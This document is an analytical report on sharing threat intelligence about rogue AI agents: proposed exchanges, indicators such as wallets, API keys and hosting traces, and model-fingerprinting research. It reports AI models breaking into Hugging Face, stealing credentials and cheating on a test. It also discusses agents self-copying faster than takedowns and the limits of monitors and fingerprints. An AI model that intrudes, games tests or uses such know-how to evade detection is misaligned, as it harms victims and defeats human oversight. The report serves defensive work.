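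The comparison with CRISP has limits because ACE could involve data more sensitive than a utility's network traffic. Customers type medical questions and trade secrets into the AI systems it would monitor. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that the data may include chat logs and suggest methods that analyse data without pooling it, such as computing on encrypted records. They also want research into the smallest set of signals that would still work. That research should probably come before the sensors are installed, since a leak from a central store of conversations could end the exchange.

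It is unclear whether ACE would have caught OpenAI's models in July. They were running inside OpenAI's research environment, so a sensor monitoring customers' requests would probably have missed them. However, the models also used accounts on four outside services, including one as a relay and another to store data. If those services had belonged to the exchange, combining their reports with Hugging Face's might have shown sooner that one agent was responsible. An independent attacker running an open-weight model on private machines would still be hard to detect, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues admit.

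The proposal leaves open who would pay for ACE and how centralised it should be. A government could sponsor it, most naturally that of the United States. Membership fees would be easier to sustain but could shut out smaller organisations that need the warnings. The immediate request is for governments to work with industry on an implementation plan.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The summer's events led to the third proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) working group. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced it on 4 August for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that NVIDIA brought together. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, study them together and publish what they learned.

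*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the principles of the draft SAFE proposal. Reviews would cover the model and its safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. No single vendor could control the findings. The group might also publish detection rules, reusable tests and machine-readable policies. Cybersecurity Dive adds that members would have deadlines, such as 72 hours to notify customers.

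Anthropic identified its three cases on 24 July and contacted the victims on 27 July, about 72 hours later, but the earliest incidents dated from April. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time before discovery. The victims were also not Anthropic customers, so the draft's separate principle of timely notice to any affected organisation would matter more to them than the deadline.

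SAFE's most distinctive feature is its emphasis on near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Muncaster, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Krell also argues that agents' failures often leave "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". Elastic's work on the Hugging Face intrusion suggests this is only partly true. Nobody can patch a model's decision to cheat on a test, but the credential theft that follows looks much like any other.

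SAFE is published as a request for comments on a draft, intended to start a discussion about a working group. It does not yet accept reports.

### Who reports, and who may read

| | Alert standard | ACE | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | AI providers and companies that run infrastructure for agents | AI developers and cloud providers, with contributions from existing sharing bodies | Organisations that had an incident or near miss |
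| What they record | Models, scaffold, TTPs, tool use, severity | Raw signals from many platforms | What failed, across the whole system |
| Machine-readable | Yes, alongside text | Yes, close to real time | Possibly the published rules and policies |
| Who may read it | Everyone | Members, with alerts to those affected and to other sharing bodies | Participants read the reports; everyone reads the guidance |
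| Status | Recommendation | Recommendation | Draft open for comment |

The proposals differ most in who may read the information. Public alerts reach small firms that belong to no information-sharing group, but attackers read them too, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that an agent may adapt its tactics after reading one. Confidential reports encourage companies to admit near misses, but everyone else has to wait for the resulting guidance. A sensible arrangement would be to publish the indicator values needed to search a network and keep the company's account of its own mistakes confidential for longer.

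A provider could soon have five recipients for a report of one incident: the public, ACE, SAFE, a government agency, and the AI sharing centre proposed in the US government's AI Action Plan. Mittelsteadt and colleagues justify a new body by arguing that existing ones have the wrong members or cover too many subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, excludes cloud companies that don't develop frontier models, and it also works on biosecurity. This is a fair argument against giving the work to the Forum, but it doesn't show that ACE and SAFE should be separate, as SAFE did not yet exist when they made it. The duplication would matter much less if all five accepted records in the same format. STIX is the obvious candidate, but neither ACE nor SAFE has committed to a format.

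All of this is voluntary, including the October guidance. Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that companies have sometimes resisted sharing schemes and that the industry might ignore the standard or adopt it unevenly, but they point out that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft already take part in the Global Signal Exchange. Events over the summer were also somewhat encouraging, because Anthropic searched for incidents after OpenAI had published one, and urged other companies to do the same. But OpenAI published after its victim had already gone public, and legal risk may make others more cautious. Antitrust and privacy law both restrict what competitors may tell each other, and the US law that protects sharing has been kept in force by short extensions.

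Undefined terms are a smaller obstacle than they were in the spring. Mittelsteadt and colleagues quoted Anthropic's view that "AI agent" had no settled definition, but argued that companies should start anyway and revise the standard as they learn, because bad habits quickly become hard to change. The October guidance has since defined agents and control incidents. There is still no agreed measure for "degree of automation", so alerts could continue to include figures like the 80 to 90% given for GTG-1002.

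Johnson also reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research to check their accounts, and should use established incident response firms. OpenAI did bring in CrowdStrike to check what its models had done in its own network and at Hugging Face, while METR and Redwood assessed the models' behaviour. These tasks require different skills, so a good investigation probably needs both kinds of reviewer. SAFE's independent governance would help only if its reviewers could see the original logs.

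Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the agencies' guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Coordinating with affected parties is one of the guidance's ten practices, but the guidance is written for the organisation whose agent misbehaved. An affected company has to wait for that organisation to notice and get in touch.

The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins. A description of TTPs would have helped them little, because their security tools had already missed the behaviour. They needed an address, an account name and a date to look up in their logs. The proposed alert standard ranks these indicators lowest.

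## Wallets, API keys and hosting as indicators

An agent running with no operator would leave exact values that defenders can search for, including wallet addresses, API keys, IP addresses and hosting accounts. A threat feed has to handle these differently. Publishing a wallet address does little damage, but publishing a live API key gives it to every reader, and an IP address may belong to another customer by the time a recipient blocks it.

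### What a wallet address shows

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the country's main sanctions list, which includes cryptocurrency addresses. OFAC's *Questions on Virtual Currency* defines a wallet as software that holds addresses for receiving currency and private keys for transferring it. One wallet can hold many addresses, so a feed normally shares an address, even if it is labelled a wallet.

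On most public blockchains, anyone can look up an address and see every payment in or out, with its time, its amount and the address at the other end. This history is permanent, so an investigator who learns of an address in December can still see its payments from March, even if the holder has stopped using it. When OFAC first listed such addresses in 2018, LexBlog (2018) noted that banks and exchanges could use an abandoned address to find related ones. However, a rule that blocks payments by address works only while the holder keeps using that address, and a new one costs nothing. Analysts using STIX should therefore let the indicator expire but keep the observable.

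A wallet address doesn't name its holder. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on AI systems that could pay for their own operation, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that whoever has the private keys controls the funds, without needing an account under a verified identity. An exchange that keeps wallets for its customers usually knows who they are, so it can often identify the customer behind an address. But it may hold many customers' coins at one address. A payment from that address doesn't show which customer made it, and blocking the address would affect them all.

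One address also does not necessarily mean one agent. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself: each copy has its own wallet, all copies share one, or each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a wallet shared with the developer. Ten copies could appear on the blockchain as ten addresses, one, or eleven. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers gain from them. In those cases the money leads back to a person, and the agent may not be rogue in the strict sense.

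The direction of a payment also matters, because sending money from an address requires its private key, while anyone can send money to it without the holder's consent. A payment from an agent's wallet to a shop or a stranger is therefore weak evidence against the recipient.

### Existing fields for addresses

None of the observable types OASIS defines in STIX 2.1 fits a cryptocurrency wallet or address. DOGESEC's *stix2extensions* (2024), a public collection of STIX extensions, adds observable types for cryptocurrency wallets and transactions, bank accounts and payment cards. It computes their identifiers from their content, as OASIS recommends. By April 2025 the project's GitHub page had three stars and no forks (copies others make to build on). Companies can use the code without starring or forking it, but these figures don't suggest wide adoption.

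| Schema | What it can hold | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| STIX 2.1 | Nothing specific to wallets | An object type |
| DOGESEC | Wallet and transaction objects | Support in recipients' software, unless they install it |
| MISP, address template | Address, currency symbol, first and last sighting, balance, totals | The blockchain; evidence of who controls the address |
| OFAC | Address of up to 256 characters, currency symbol, name of the blocked person | The address's role in an incident |

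An indicator for a blockchain address may need to name the blockchain as well as the currency, because the same address can exist on several blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies ERC-8004, a protocol for registering AI agents on a blockchain. The protocol's identity registry has the same address on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Each blockchain has a separate history for that address, so an analyst who has only the address can't tell which history is meant.

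MISP's address template also has a fixed list of currency symbols that omits SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. MISP's transaction template holds a transaction number, a value and an address, but doesn't label the address as the sender's or the recipient's.

The law requires US companies to act on the wallet addresses in OFAC's sanctions list. A company that finds it holds a blocked person's currency must deny everyone access to it, report it to OFAC within ten business days, and report it again every year. The list's search tool returns only exact matches for an address, so a search with one mistyped character finds nothing. OFAC also warns that its listings are unlikely to be exhaustive, so an address that isn't listed may still belong to a blocked person.

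This precedent fits a rogue agent badly because OFAC lists an address as an identifier of a blocked person, and a rogue agent may have no person behind it. The Treasury had a related problem with Tornado Cash, an Ethereum payment program it sanctioned in 2022, because nobody could alter or switch off parts of the program. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that those parts weren't property that OFAC could block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

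A shared record of an agent's wallet would need the address, the blockchain, the dates of first and last use, and the sender's reason for linking the address to the agent. Where possible, it should also include the ID of a transaction that supports the link. Recipients can then look up that evidence themselves, which they can't do with most evidence in a threat feed.

### Agents that have held wallets

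AI agents have held wallets in several public experiments, usually with people closely involved. The agent tee_hee_he had an account on X and an Ethereum wallet. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the credentials for both were created in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, and stayed there during the run, so no developer could act as the agent. A timed release later let people recover them. A payment from this wallet during the run is about as close as anyone has come to a payment made by an agent alone, but the blockchain entry by itself would not distinguish it from any other payment.

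In Spore.fun, an experiment by Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, agents compete and produce "child" agents. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent "dies" if its market valuation falls below a certain level, and whatever remains in its wallet goes back to its parent. An analyst who saw only the payments could mistake this for a theft, since in both cases one address empties into another.

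*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks from March. Each had a fixed monthly budget, and running out of money counted as death. The agents could monitor wallets, among other things, and the project recorded its first income earned from outside. People created the accounts because, in the researchers' view, an agent can't obtain an identity or a wallet on its own.

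That seems to contradict Qu and colleagues, since any program can generate a private key and an address without permission. The two papers probably describe different things, because an account with an exchange or cloud company that checks identity documents is much harder to get than an address. Those companies are therefore among the few places where an investigator might connect an agent's money to a person.

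A wallet that belongs to an AI project isn't evidence that an AI controls it. Yu, Zhao and Sui (*Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, 2026) examined ten projects that offered AI investment agents. Four of the projects had public addresses, but even for those, the researchers couldn't tell whether software or a person had signed the transactions. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a wallet lets an agent trade without human approval, but the agent remains under human control because its operator can still shut down the servers.

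Ordinary software also makes many automated payments, so a wallet that makes thousands of tiny payments at all hours is not unusual. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) describes a product that lets customers have an assistant make such payments. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, counted 198.9 million payments since May 2025 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it. These payments totalled about $52.7 million, or 26 cents each on average.

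A more convincing indicator would connect the wallet to something else in an incident. Some services that sell access to models accept cryptocurrency, as Qu and colleagues note. Suppose an investigator finds an API key on a hacked server, and the key's issuer sees that one wallet address paid for all the credit on the key's account. The issuer can then connect the wallet, the key and the server, which neither the victim nor an observer of the blockchain could do alone.

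### Three ways to share an API key

An API key is visible to the provider that issued it, to the customer, and to anyone who searches a machine where the customer or the agent left it. Network operators normally can't see it because the connection is encrypted. The provider can look up which account the key belongs to and which requests used it, with their times and source addresses.

The account holder may not be responsible for those requests. If the agent stole the key, the account belongs to a victim. Other thieves may have found the same key, in which case the provider's log mixes their requests with the agent's and the account holder's.

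A live API key must never go into a feed in readable form, since any recipient could run up charges on the customer's account. *STIX2.0 to STIX2.1 changes* lists a new optional text field in the user account object, `credential`, that could hold such a key. Under the specification, the field is for readable credentials that analysts find in malware, such as a password built into a program, but a hurried analyst might well paste a customer's key there.

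| What the sender shares | Who can match it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The key's identifier, a label that isn't secret | The issuer, and customers whose logs record the label | Someone who finds only the key may not know its label |
| A hash of the key | Anyone who already has the key or sees it in use | Everyone must use the same hash function |
| The key itself, privately, with its issuer | The issuer | Other defenders learn nothing unless the issuer tells them |

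Each access key for Amazon's cloud service has a public ID and a secret part. Requests include only the ID, so a log can record which key someone used without exposing the secret. Other companies show customers the last few characters of a key instead. Four characters, each an upper-case letter, lower-case letter or digit, allow 62⁴ combinations, or about 14.8 million. A provider with 100 million keys would have about seven keys per ending on average, so the ending alone doesn't identify a key.

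A hash does identify one key, and whether it keeps the key secret depends on how many values an attacker would have to try. For a key of 40 random characters and for an IPv4 address, the numbers are:

62⁴⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁷¹ ≈ 2²³⁸

2³² = 4,294,967,296

The key therefore has about 238 bits of randomness and the address has at most 32. Hashing barely protects the address, because a computer that tests a billion values a second can hash every IPv4 address in 4.3 seconds and see which one matches. Trying every key at the same speed would take more than 10⁵⁵ years, so hashing protects the key for all practical purposes.

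Many keys begin with fixed characters that show who issued them, and only the random characters make a key harder to guess. A key with just eight random characters would have about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ possible values, and the same computer could try them all in two and a half days. Passwords that people choose are often even easier to guess. An exchange should therefore accept hashes only for types of key that it knows to be long and random.

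Matching can also be delayed until a key is next used. A careful provider stores only hashes of its customers' keys, each computed with an extra random value, and it can't compare these with an ordinary hash from a feed. When somebody next uses the key, the provider can compute the ordinary hash and find the match.

MISP's credential template can already hold a hashed API key. It allows the type "api-key" and the format "hashed", and can record whether anyone has notified the victim or the service. The hash would go into a field called `password`. The template has no separate fields for the issuer, the hash function or whether the key still works, so a sender would have to put all three in the free-text description. A recipient's software needs the issuer and the hash function before it can match anything.

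### Partial hashes and secret scanning

Defenders have solved similar problems with leaked passwords. Pwned Passwords, a service run by the security researcher Troy Hunt, lets people check whether a password has appeared in a known breach without sending the password. The user's software hashes the password and sends only the first five of the hash's 40 characters. The service returns the remaining characters of every hash in its collection that begins with those five, and the user's software checks them for a match.

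Each character of the hash has 16 possible values, so five characters divide the collection into 16⁵ = 1,048,576 groups. An exchange that held the hashes of 10 million stolen API keys would return about ten per request. Its operator would see which group was requested, but not which key was being checked or whether it matched.

For API keys, this method mostly protects the party making the query. A full hash already keeps the key secret, but a bank that sends one reveals that it has found a particular stolen key. The method doesn't suit IP addresses because each group contains about 4,096 IPv4 addresses, few enough for the exchange to list every address the bank might mean and for the bank to reverse every hash it gets back.

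Secret-scanning programmes show how to send a key to its issuer automatically. Companies tell GitHub, the site where developers publish code, what their keys look like. GitHub searches public code for matching text and sends the full key only to the company concerned, which could already recognise it. The company checks whether the key is real and can then revoke it or warn the customer.

The same arrangement would work for keys that investigators find after an agent's break-in, and it should usually come first. The issuer can revoke the key, look up everything else the agent did with it, and search for similar accounts. It can then publish the key's identifier or hash, along with the revocation date, for others to check. After that date the indicator no longer helps to stop the agent, but other victims can still use it to search old files and logs.

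Revoking a key also stops the customer's own software from working. An issuer might want to watch the agent for a few hours before cutting it off, but the customer is paying for the agent's requests in the meantime, so the issuer would need a good reason to wait and probably the customer's agreement.

### Hosting traces

Machines leave more kinds of trace than money or keys do. The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates.

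| Trace | Who can see it | Fields a record needs | Useful for | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Every machine the agent contacts; the hosting company | Address, port, start and end times | Hours to weeks | Other customers share or inherit it |
| Network number | Anyone | Number and company name | Years | It covers all the company's customers |
| TLS fingerprint | The server that receives the connection; network operators | Fingerprint and the method used to compute it | Until the software changes | It identifies software, not the user |
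| Container image | The machine's owner; the site that stores the image | Hash of the image and where it came from | Until somebody rebuilds the image | Popular images run on many machines |
| Rented GPU account | The hosting company | Reference number, type of GPU, start and end times | While the account is open, and longer in logs | The account may be stolen |
| Exposed inference server | Anyone who scans the internet | Address, port, software, times seen | Until the owner secures it | The owner may be a victim |

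An autonomous system number identifies a block of addresses under one operator, such as a cloud company, so an investigator can use it to find out whom to contact. MISP has a template for ranking these networks by how much malicious activity they host each day. A large cloud company may rank high just because of its size.

A TLS fingerprint is a short string that software derives from the list of encryption methods and options a client sends to a server before encryption begins. Programs differ in what they list, but an agent that makes its requests with a common Python library has the same fingerprint as every other script that uses the library in the same way. The fingerprint is more useful for spotting contradictions, such as a visitor that identifies itself as a web browser but has the fingerprint of a script.

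STIX has no standard field for this fingerprint. Its network traffic object has predefined extensions for web requests and three other kinds of detail, but none for TLS. MISP records the equivalent for SSH, a protocol for controlling remote machines, in its template for Cowrie. Cowrie is a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers so that defenders can study them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents, which might show whether agents' connections differ from those of ordinary scripts.

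Developers often package a program as a container image, which includes everything the program needs to run, and they could package an agent's scaffold the same way. An image usually has a readable label, such as "latest", and a hash. The record must include the hash, because a developer can move the label to a different image at any time. Like other file hashes, it matches only exact copies.

An exposed inference server is a machine that runs a model and answers requests from anyone on the internet, often because its owner forgot to set a password. An agent that finds one can use the model without paying. A report about the agent should include the server, but the owner's only fault is configuring it badly.

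A hosting record needs a field for the machine's role, because the right response depends on it. If the agent rented the machine, the hosting company should close the account. If the agent hijacked it, somebody should warn the owner. If the agent only used a public service that runs on the machine, the service should remove the agent's account and keep operating. STIX's infrastructure object has a field for the type of infrastructure, with suggested terms such as command and control. None of these terms covers a server that runs a model, but senders may add their own.

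Hosting information may also give defenders the quickest way to stop an agent. Qu and colleagues observe that a self-funding agent still depends on its host, and shutting down its only machine disables it whatever its wallet contains. Once it can copy itself, they express the condition for survival as a race:

rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

If hosting companies close three of an agent's copies a day, an agent that starts two a day will eventually run out of machines, while one that starts four will spread. The rate of closures depends partly on how fast victims' reports reach the companies that can act on them, so a record that arrives a week late may be accurate but useless for containing the agent.

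### Harm from blocking shared addresses

Blocking an IP address is easy, but in the cloud it often affects people unconnected to the threat, even before the address passes to another customer. Content delivery networks put many unrelated sites behind the same address, and mobile networks do something similar with their subscribers. If an agent uses one of 500 sites that share an address, a firm that blocks the address also loses access to the other 499.

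Blocking more addresses does more damage. In April 2018 Russia's communications regulator tried to stop the messaging service Telegram by blocking millions of IP addresses at Amazon and Google. Unrelated websites and services went down, while many people could still use Telegram.

A feed can reduce the harm by labelling each address by kind. MISP's template for data from CrowdSec, a company that collects reports of malicious addresses, has a field for the kind of false positive an address may be. It has another for a background noise score, which is high for addresses involved in mild, untargeted mass attacks.

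It also helps to ask recipients to search instead of block. Suppose an agent rented the machine at 198.51.100.77 for 2 hours and 41 minutes. The sender can limit the pattern to that period:

```text
[network-traffic:src_ref.value = '198.51.100.77']
  START t'2026-11-03T09:10:00Z' STOP t'2026-11-03T11:51:00Z'
```

Each recipient can now check whether the agent contacted it that morning, and the next customer to rent the address isn't affected. The record will arrive too late to block anything, but that is usually the case for an address that changes hands so quickly.

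### What a missing agent identifier could show

Wallets, keys and addresses identify an agent indirectly. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that legitimate agents identify themselves when they deal with critical infrastructure, such as a power company. The agent would attach a lasting identifier to its traffic, and the company could verify that identifier cryptographically. Companies currently know little about how agents behave, and logs of these identifiers would show them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or encourage such identifiers, and to agree on compatible standards before companies settle on incompatible ones.

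An agent with no identifier would stand out only if nearly all legitimate agents had one. Suppose 10,000 agents contact a power company in a month, and ten of them are rogue and have no identifier.

| Share of the 9,990 legitimate agents with an identifier | Legitimate agents without one | Rogue agents without one | Chance that an agent without one is rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,996 | 10 | 0.25% |
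| 99% | about 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 10 | 50% |

At 60% adoption, the company would investigate about 400 agents for every rogue one it found. Even at 99.9%, a missing identifier would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that an agent was rogue. The company would also have to recognise that the visitor was an agent, since people and ordinary programs would have no identifier either.

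An identifier doesn't show that an agent is under control. An agent might steal one, or keep using its own after its operator has lost control. OpenAI's models had a responsible operator when they broke into Hugging Face, and a valid identifier wouldn't have made them harmless. But Hugging Face could have used it to find out whom to call five days before OpenAI came forward. An identifier scheme would therefore need a current contact for each operator and a quick way for the operator to revoke an identifier.

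Registration means little if nobody checks it, as experience with ERC-8004 shows. The protocol launched in January 2026, and by mid-May its registries on three blockchains had more than 170,000 entries. Xiong and colleagues found a valid registration file that named at least one service endpoint (an address where others can reach the agent) for 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. Together these were roughly 12,000 entries, or 7% of the total. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets owned more than half of the registered agents.

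ERC-8004 also lets users rate agents, but the median cost of making or ruining a reputation with fake ratings was under six cents on all three blockchains. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, appeared to be fake accounts under common control. Removing those accounts' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings at all. Defenders shouldn't treat a good score as a sign that an agent is safe.

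The protocol does have some features worth copying. Its identifier combines the blockchain's number, the registry's address and a serial number, so it is clear which blockchain an entry belongs to. An entry can also name a wallet for payments, which the owner can change only with a signature that proves control of the new wallet. If the owner transfers the entry, the protocol clears the wallet field. A threat record that cites an agent's identifier should therefore include the date, because both the owner and the wallet may have changed since.

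### Privacy limits on account data

The most informative records are also the most private. A provider or hosting company may have an account holder's name, email address, payment card and full request history. If an agent stole the account, all of these records describe the person it was stolen from.

The law limits what companies may share. EU law treats an IP address or account number as personal data if a company can reasonably link it to a person. It recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, but only as far as necessary. The US Act of 2015 requires companies to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat before they share an indicator. Companies can rarely share a customer's name under either law, but they can probably share the times when an agent used the customer's key.

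Hashing the private fields isn't enough to protect them. Email addresses are easy to guess, and criminals trade lists of billions of real ones, so anyone with such a list could hash every entry and look for matches. Mixing a secret key known only to members of an exchange into each hash would stop outsiders from doing this, but a member could still hash all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses in seconds.

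A random reference number is safer. The hosting company could assign one to the suspicious account, share it with the exchange, and keep the link to the customer's name in its own records. Other members could then report what they know about the same case, and police could ask the company for the name through the usual legal process. But two companies with the same customer would assign different numbers and wouldn't notice the connection. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend investing in privacy-preserving technology for agent identifiers. That technology would also have to find such connections in account data without exposing customers.

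Linking a wallet address to a name reveals private information, even though the address itself is already public. Once a feed publishes that link, anyone can read the person's past and future payments at that address, and nobody can make those records private. A mistaken listing would be hard to undo because recipients may keep it after the sender revokes it. When a company blocks someone's currency under US sanctions, that person can apply to OFAC for its release. An exchange for agent indicators would need a similar way for people to challenge a listing, and a rule against publishing a name when an address alone is enough.

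## Model fingerprints and agent behaviour as indicators

A rogue agent can abandon a wallet, an API key or a rented machine and keep operating. Defenders would therefore like to recognise traits closer to the agent itself, such as its underlying model or its behaviour. The three established ways to identify a model require access to its files, its answers and the network that carries its traffic, respectively. Much of the research from 2026 adds a fourth source, the agent's actions on a website or server that somebody else controls.

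### Hashing the weight files

If the owner of a hijacked server finds a large model that nobody at the company installed, they can compute a SHA-256 hash of each file and compare it with the hashes that public repositories list. A match practically proves that the files are identical. Large models usually come in several files, so the record needs a hash for each.

Changing a single bit of a model file changes its hash, and people change model files for ordinary reasons. Many quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The smaller files have different hashes, although the model answers most questions much as before. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, also changes the hashes. Similarity hashing helps little once most of the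 weights have changed.

The method also needs the files. The owner of the server has them, but a company that the agent attacks from that server doesn't.

### Questioning the model

Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, called itself GPT-4, and that several other open-weight models called themselves ChatGPT. Their tool identifies a model by sending it eight fixed questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. A good question draws replies that differ between models but stay similar for the same model across applications.

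They trained the tool on 42 model versions, each placed in simulated applications with varied instructions, randomness settings and surrounding software. They then tested it on applications with settings that had not appeared in training. The tool identified the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and 90% of the time with three. It was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mostly because it confused that model with closely related ones such as Smaug, another company's fine-tuned version of the same model.

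That weakness matters because an agent with its own weights could well be running a modified copy. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, tested whether fingerprints can trace modified models to their origin. They used 22 open-weight models with a documented parent, including ten that developers had instruction-tuned and six they had quantized. For each model, every method had to pick the parent from up to 19 candidates. LLMmap identified the correct parent for 5 models, REEF, an earlier method that compares models' internal activity, for 15, and the researchers' own method, BReF, for all 22.

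BReF asks 971 multiple-choice questions and reads the probability that the model assigns to each of four answers. It then repeats every question with 13 small edits, such as an extra space, and measures how each probability moves:

response = log(probability after the edit / probability before it)

If an extra space raises the probability of answer B from 0.40 to 0.50, the response is log(1.25), or about 0.22. A derived model's probabilities tend to move in the same directions as its parent's, so BReF compares the directions on the 25 questions where both models' responses are largest. The test takes 13,594 inputs per model, which one GPU can process in under seven minutes.

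The true parent was always on the list, so the experiment doesn't show what BReF would do with a model whose parent is missing. Reordering the answers reduced its score to between 18 and 20 out of 22. BReF also needs the answer probabilities, which many APIs don't return, but an investigator who has seized the files can run the model and read the probabilities directly. In that case, the natural first step is to check the files' hash, then search for the parent if the hash matches nothing.

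Identifying a model through questions is harder when it runs inside a working agent, partly because the scaffold changes what the model reads and what an observer sees of its replies. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, ran 24 models in three coding scaffolds, and LLMmap's accuracy dropped to between 45% and 57%. Their own method, LIDAR, gives the agent three pairs of small programming tasks and records how it works on them. One pair includes a version in which the tests first fail with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the agent retries immediately or looks for the cause. LIDAR identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the scaffold.

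LIDAR performed worse when some of the models were missing from the reference set. It correctly identified 71% to 76% of samples from known models and mistook 12% to 15% of samples from unknown models for known ones. It also uses a separate set of references for each scaffold, and Wang and colleagues haven't tested it on an unknown scaffold.

LIDAR was designed to catch companies that secretly serve a different model from the one they advertise, so the tester controls the machine and sets the tasks. *AgentTrace* (2026) also identifies the model behind an agent through controlled tests, using strict tools such as a Python executor. The victim of an intrusion can't run these tests because they can't set the intruder programming tasks.

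### Patterns in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of messages but not their size or timing. An agent that generates images, for example, sends some text, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses such patterns to recognise which agent a person is talking to. Its tool, AgentPrint, divides the traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and passes the counts to a neural network.

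AgentPrint identified 50 agents with 86.7% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.866. The median F1 score stayed above 0.80 when the researchers added agents that were not in the training data. The observer has to be on the route between the person and the service, such as an internet provider or an office network operator.

These results may not apply to rogue agents. The 50 agents were specialised assistants, and Zhang and colleagues recorded the conversation between each assistant and its user, which a rogue agent does not have. The requests a rogue agent's scaffold sends to a model provider might show similar patterns, but testing this would require a new experiment, and an agent that runs the model on its own machine sends no such requests.

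AgentPrint also identifies an agent product, a combination of model, scaffold and tools. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) separates these parts more carefully by running three open-source web agents on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and comparing their encrypted connections, web requests and browser behaviour. Any consistent difference between the three must come from the scaffold.

Collecting traffic fingerprints also puts users' privacy at risk. Zhang and colleagues guessed the occupational group of each of 49 volunteers from the mix of agents that person preferred, and the right group was among their top three guesses 69% of the time. An exchange that collected traffic fingerprints to find rogue agents would hold the same information about ordinary users.

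### Ten rogue agents in a million

Even a perfect model fingerprint would not identify an individual agent, because many agents run the same popular model. Suppose 1,000,000 agent instances are running, ten of them are rogue, and all ten use a model that accounts for 5% of the instances. A perfect fingerprint for that model would match 50,000 instances, 49,990 of them legitimate. Agents that share a model differ in their prompts, memory, accounts and history, and the weights contain none of these.

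A test for rogue behaviour itself runs into a similar problem. If it catches 95% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the expected results are:

true matches = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false matches = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one match in a thousand is right. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each match would need almost 1,700 hours to find nine or ten agents. A false alarm rate of 1% may also be optimistic, since LIDAR often mistook unknown models for known ones, although that is a different kind of error.

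A second test with the same error rates would leave about nine rogue agents and 100 others if the two tests' errors were independent. They might not be, because an honest agent with an unusual job, such as testing a company's defences, could set off both.

Using evidence from the incident to narrow the candidates helps more. Suppose hosting records show that an attack came from one of 40 rented machines. The same test, applied to those 40, gives 0.95 expected true matches and 0.39 false ones, so a match is right about 71% of the time. A shared record should therefore include the fingerprint, the address, key, wallet or account that connects it to the incident, and the relevant times. Recipients can search for the exact values first, then use the fingerprint to choose among the results.

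### What a website can see

A victim usually sees only what an agent does, so several groups have tried to identify models from their actions. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models carry out research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, while a script in the pages recorded clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and the pauses between them. The highest F1 score for a single model was 96%, and the average across all models was 73% to 79%, depending on the task.

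Those scores depend heavily on having training data from the same conditions. The table gives average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What differed from the training data | Models | Matching data in training | No matching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Prompt | 4 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Website | 14 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Task on the same website | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 |
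| Software that serves the model | 3 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.83–0.84 |

Guessing among six models would score about 0.17, so a classifier trained on one scaffold was roughly useless on the other. A classifier trained on both scaffolds scored 0.74 to 0.81. A defender therefore needs examples from an agent's scaffold before using this method to identify the agent's model, and a rogue agent may use a scaffold that nobody else has.

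The classifier also needs a fairly long visit. After five recorded events its average score was 0.12, against about 0.07 for guessing, and it took 100 events to reach 0.72. An intruder that needs only a few requests to steal a password produces too few events for the classifier to be reliable.

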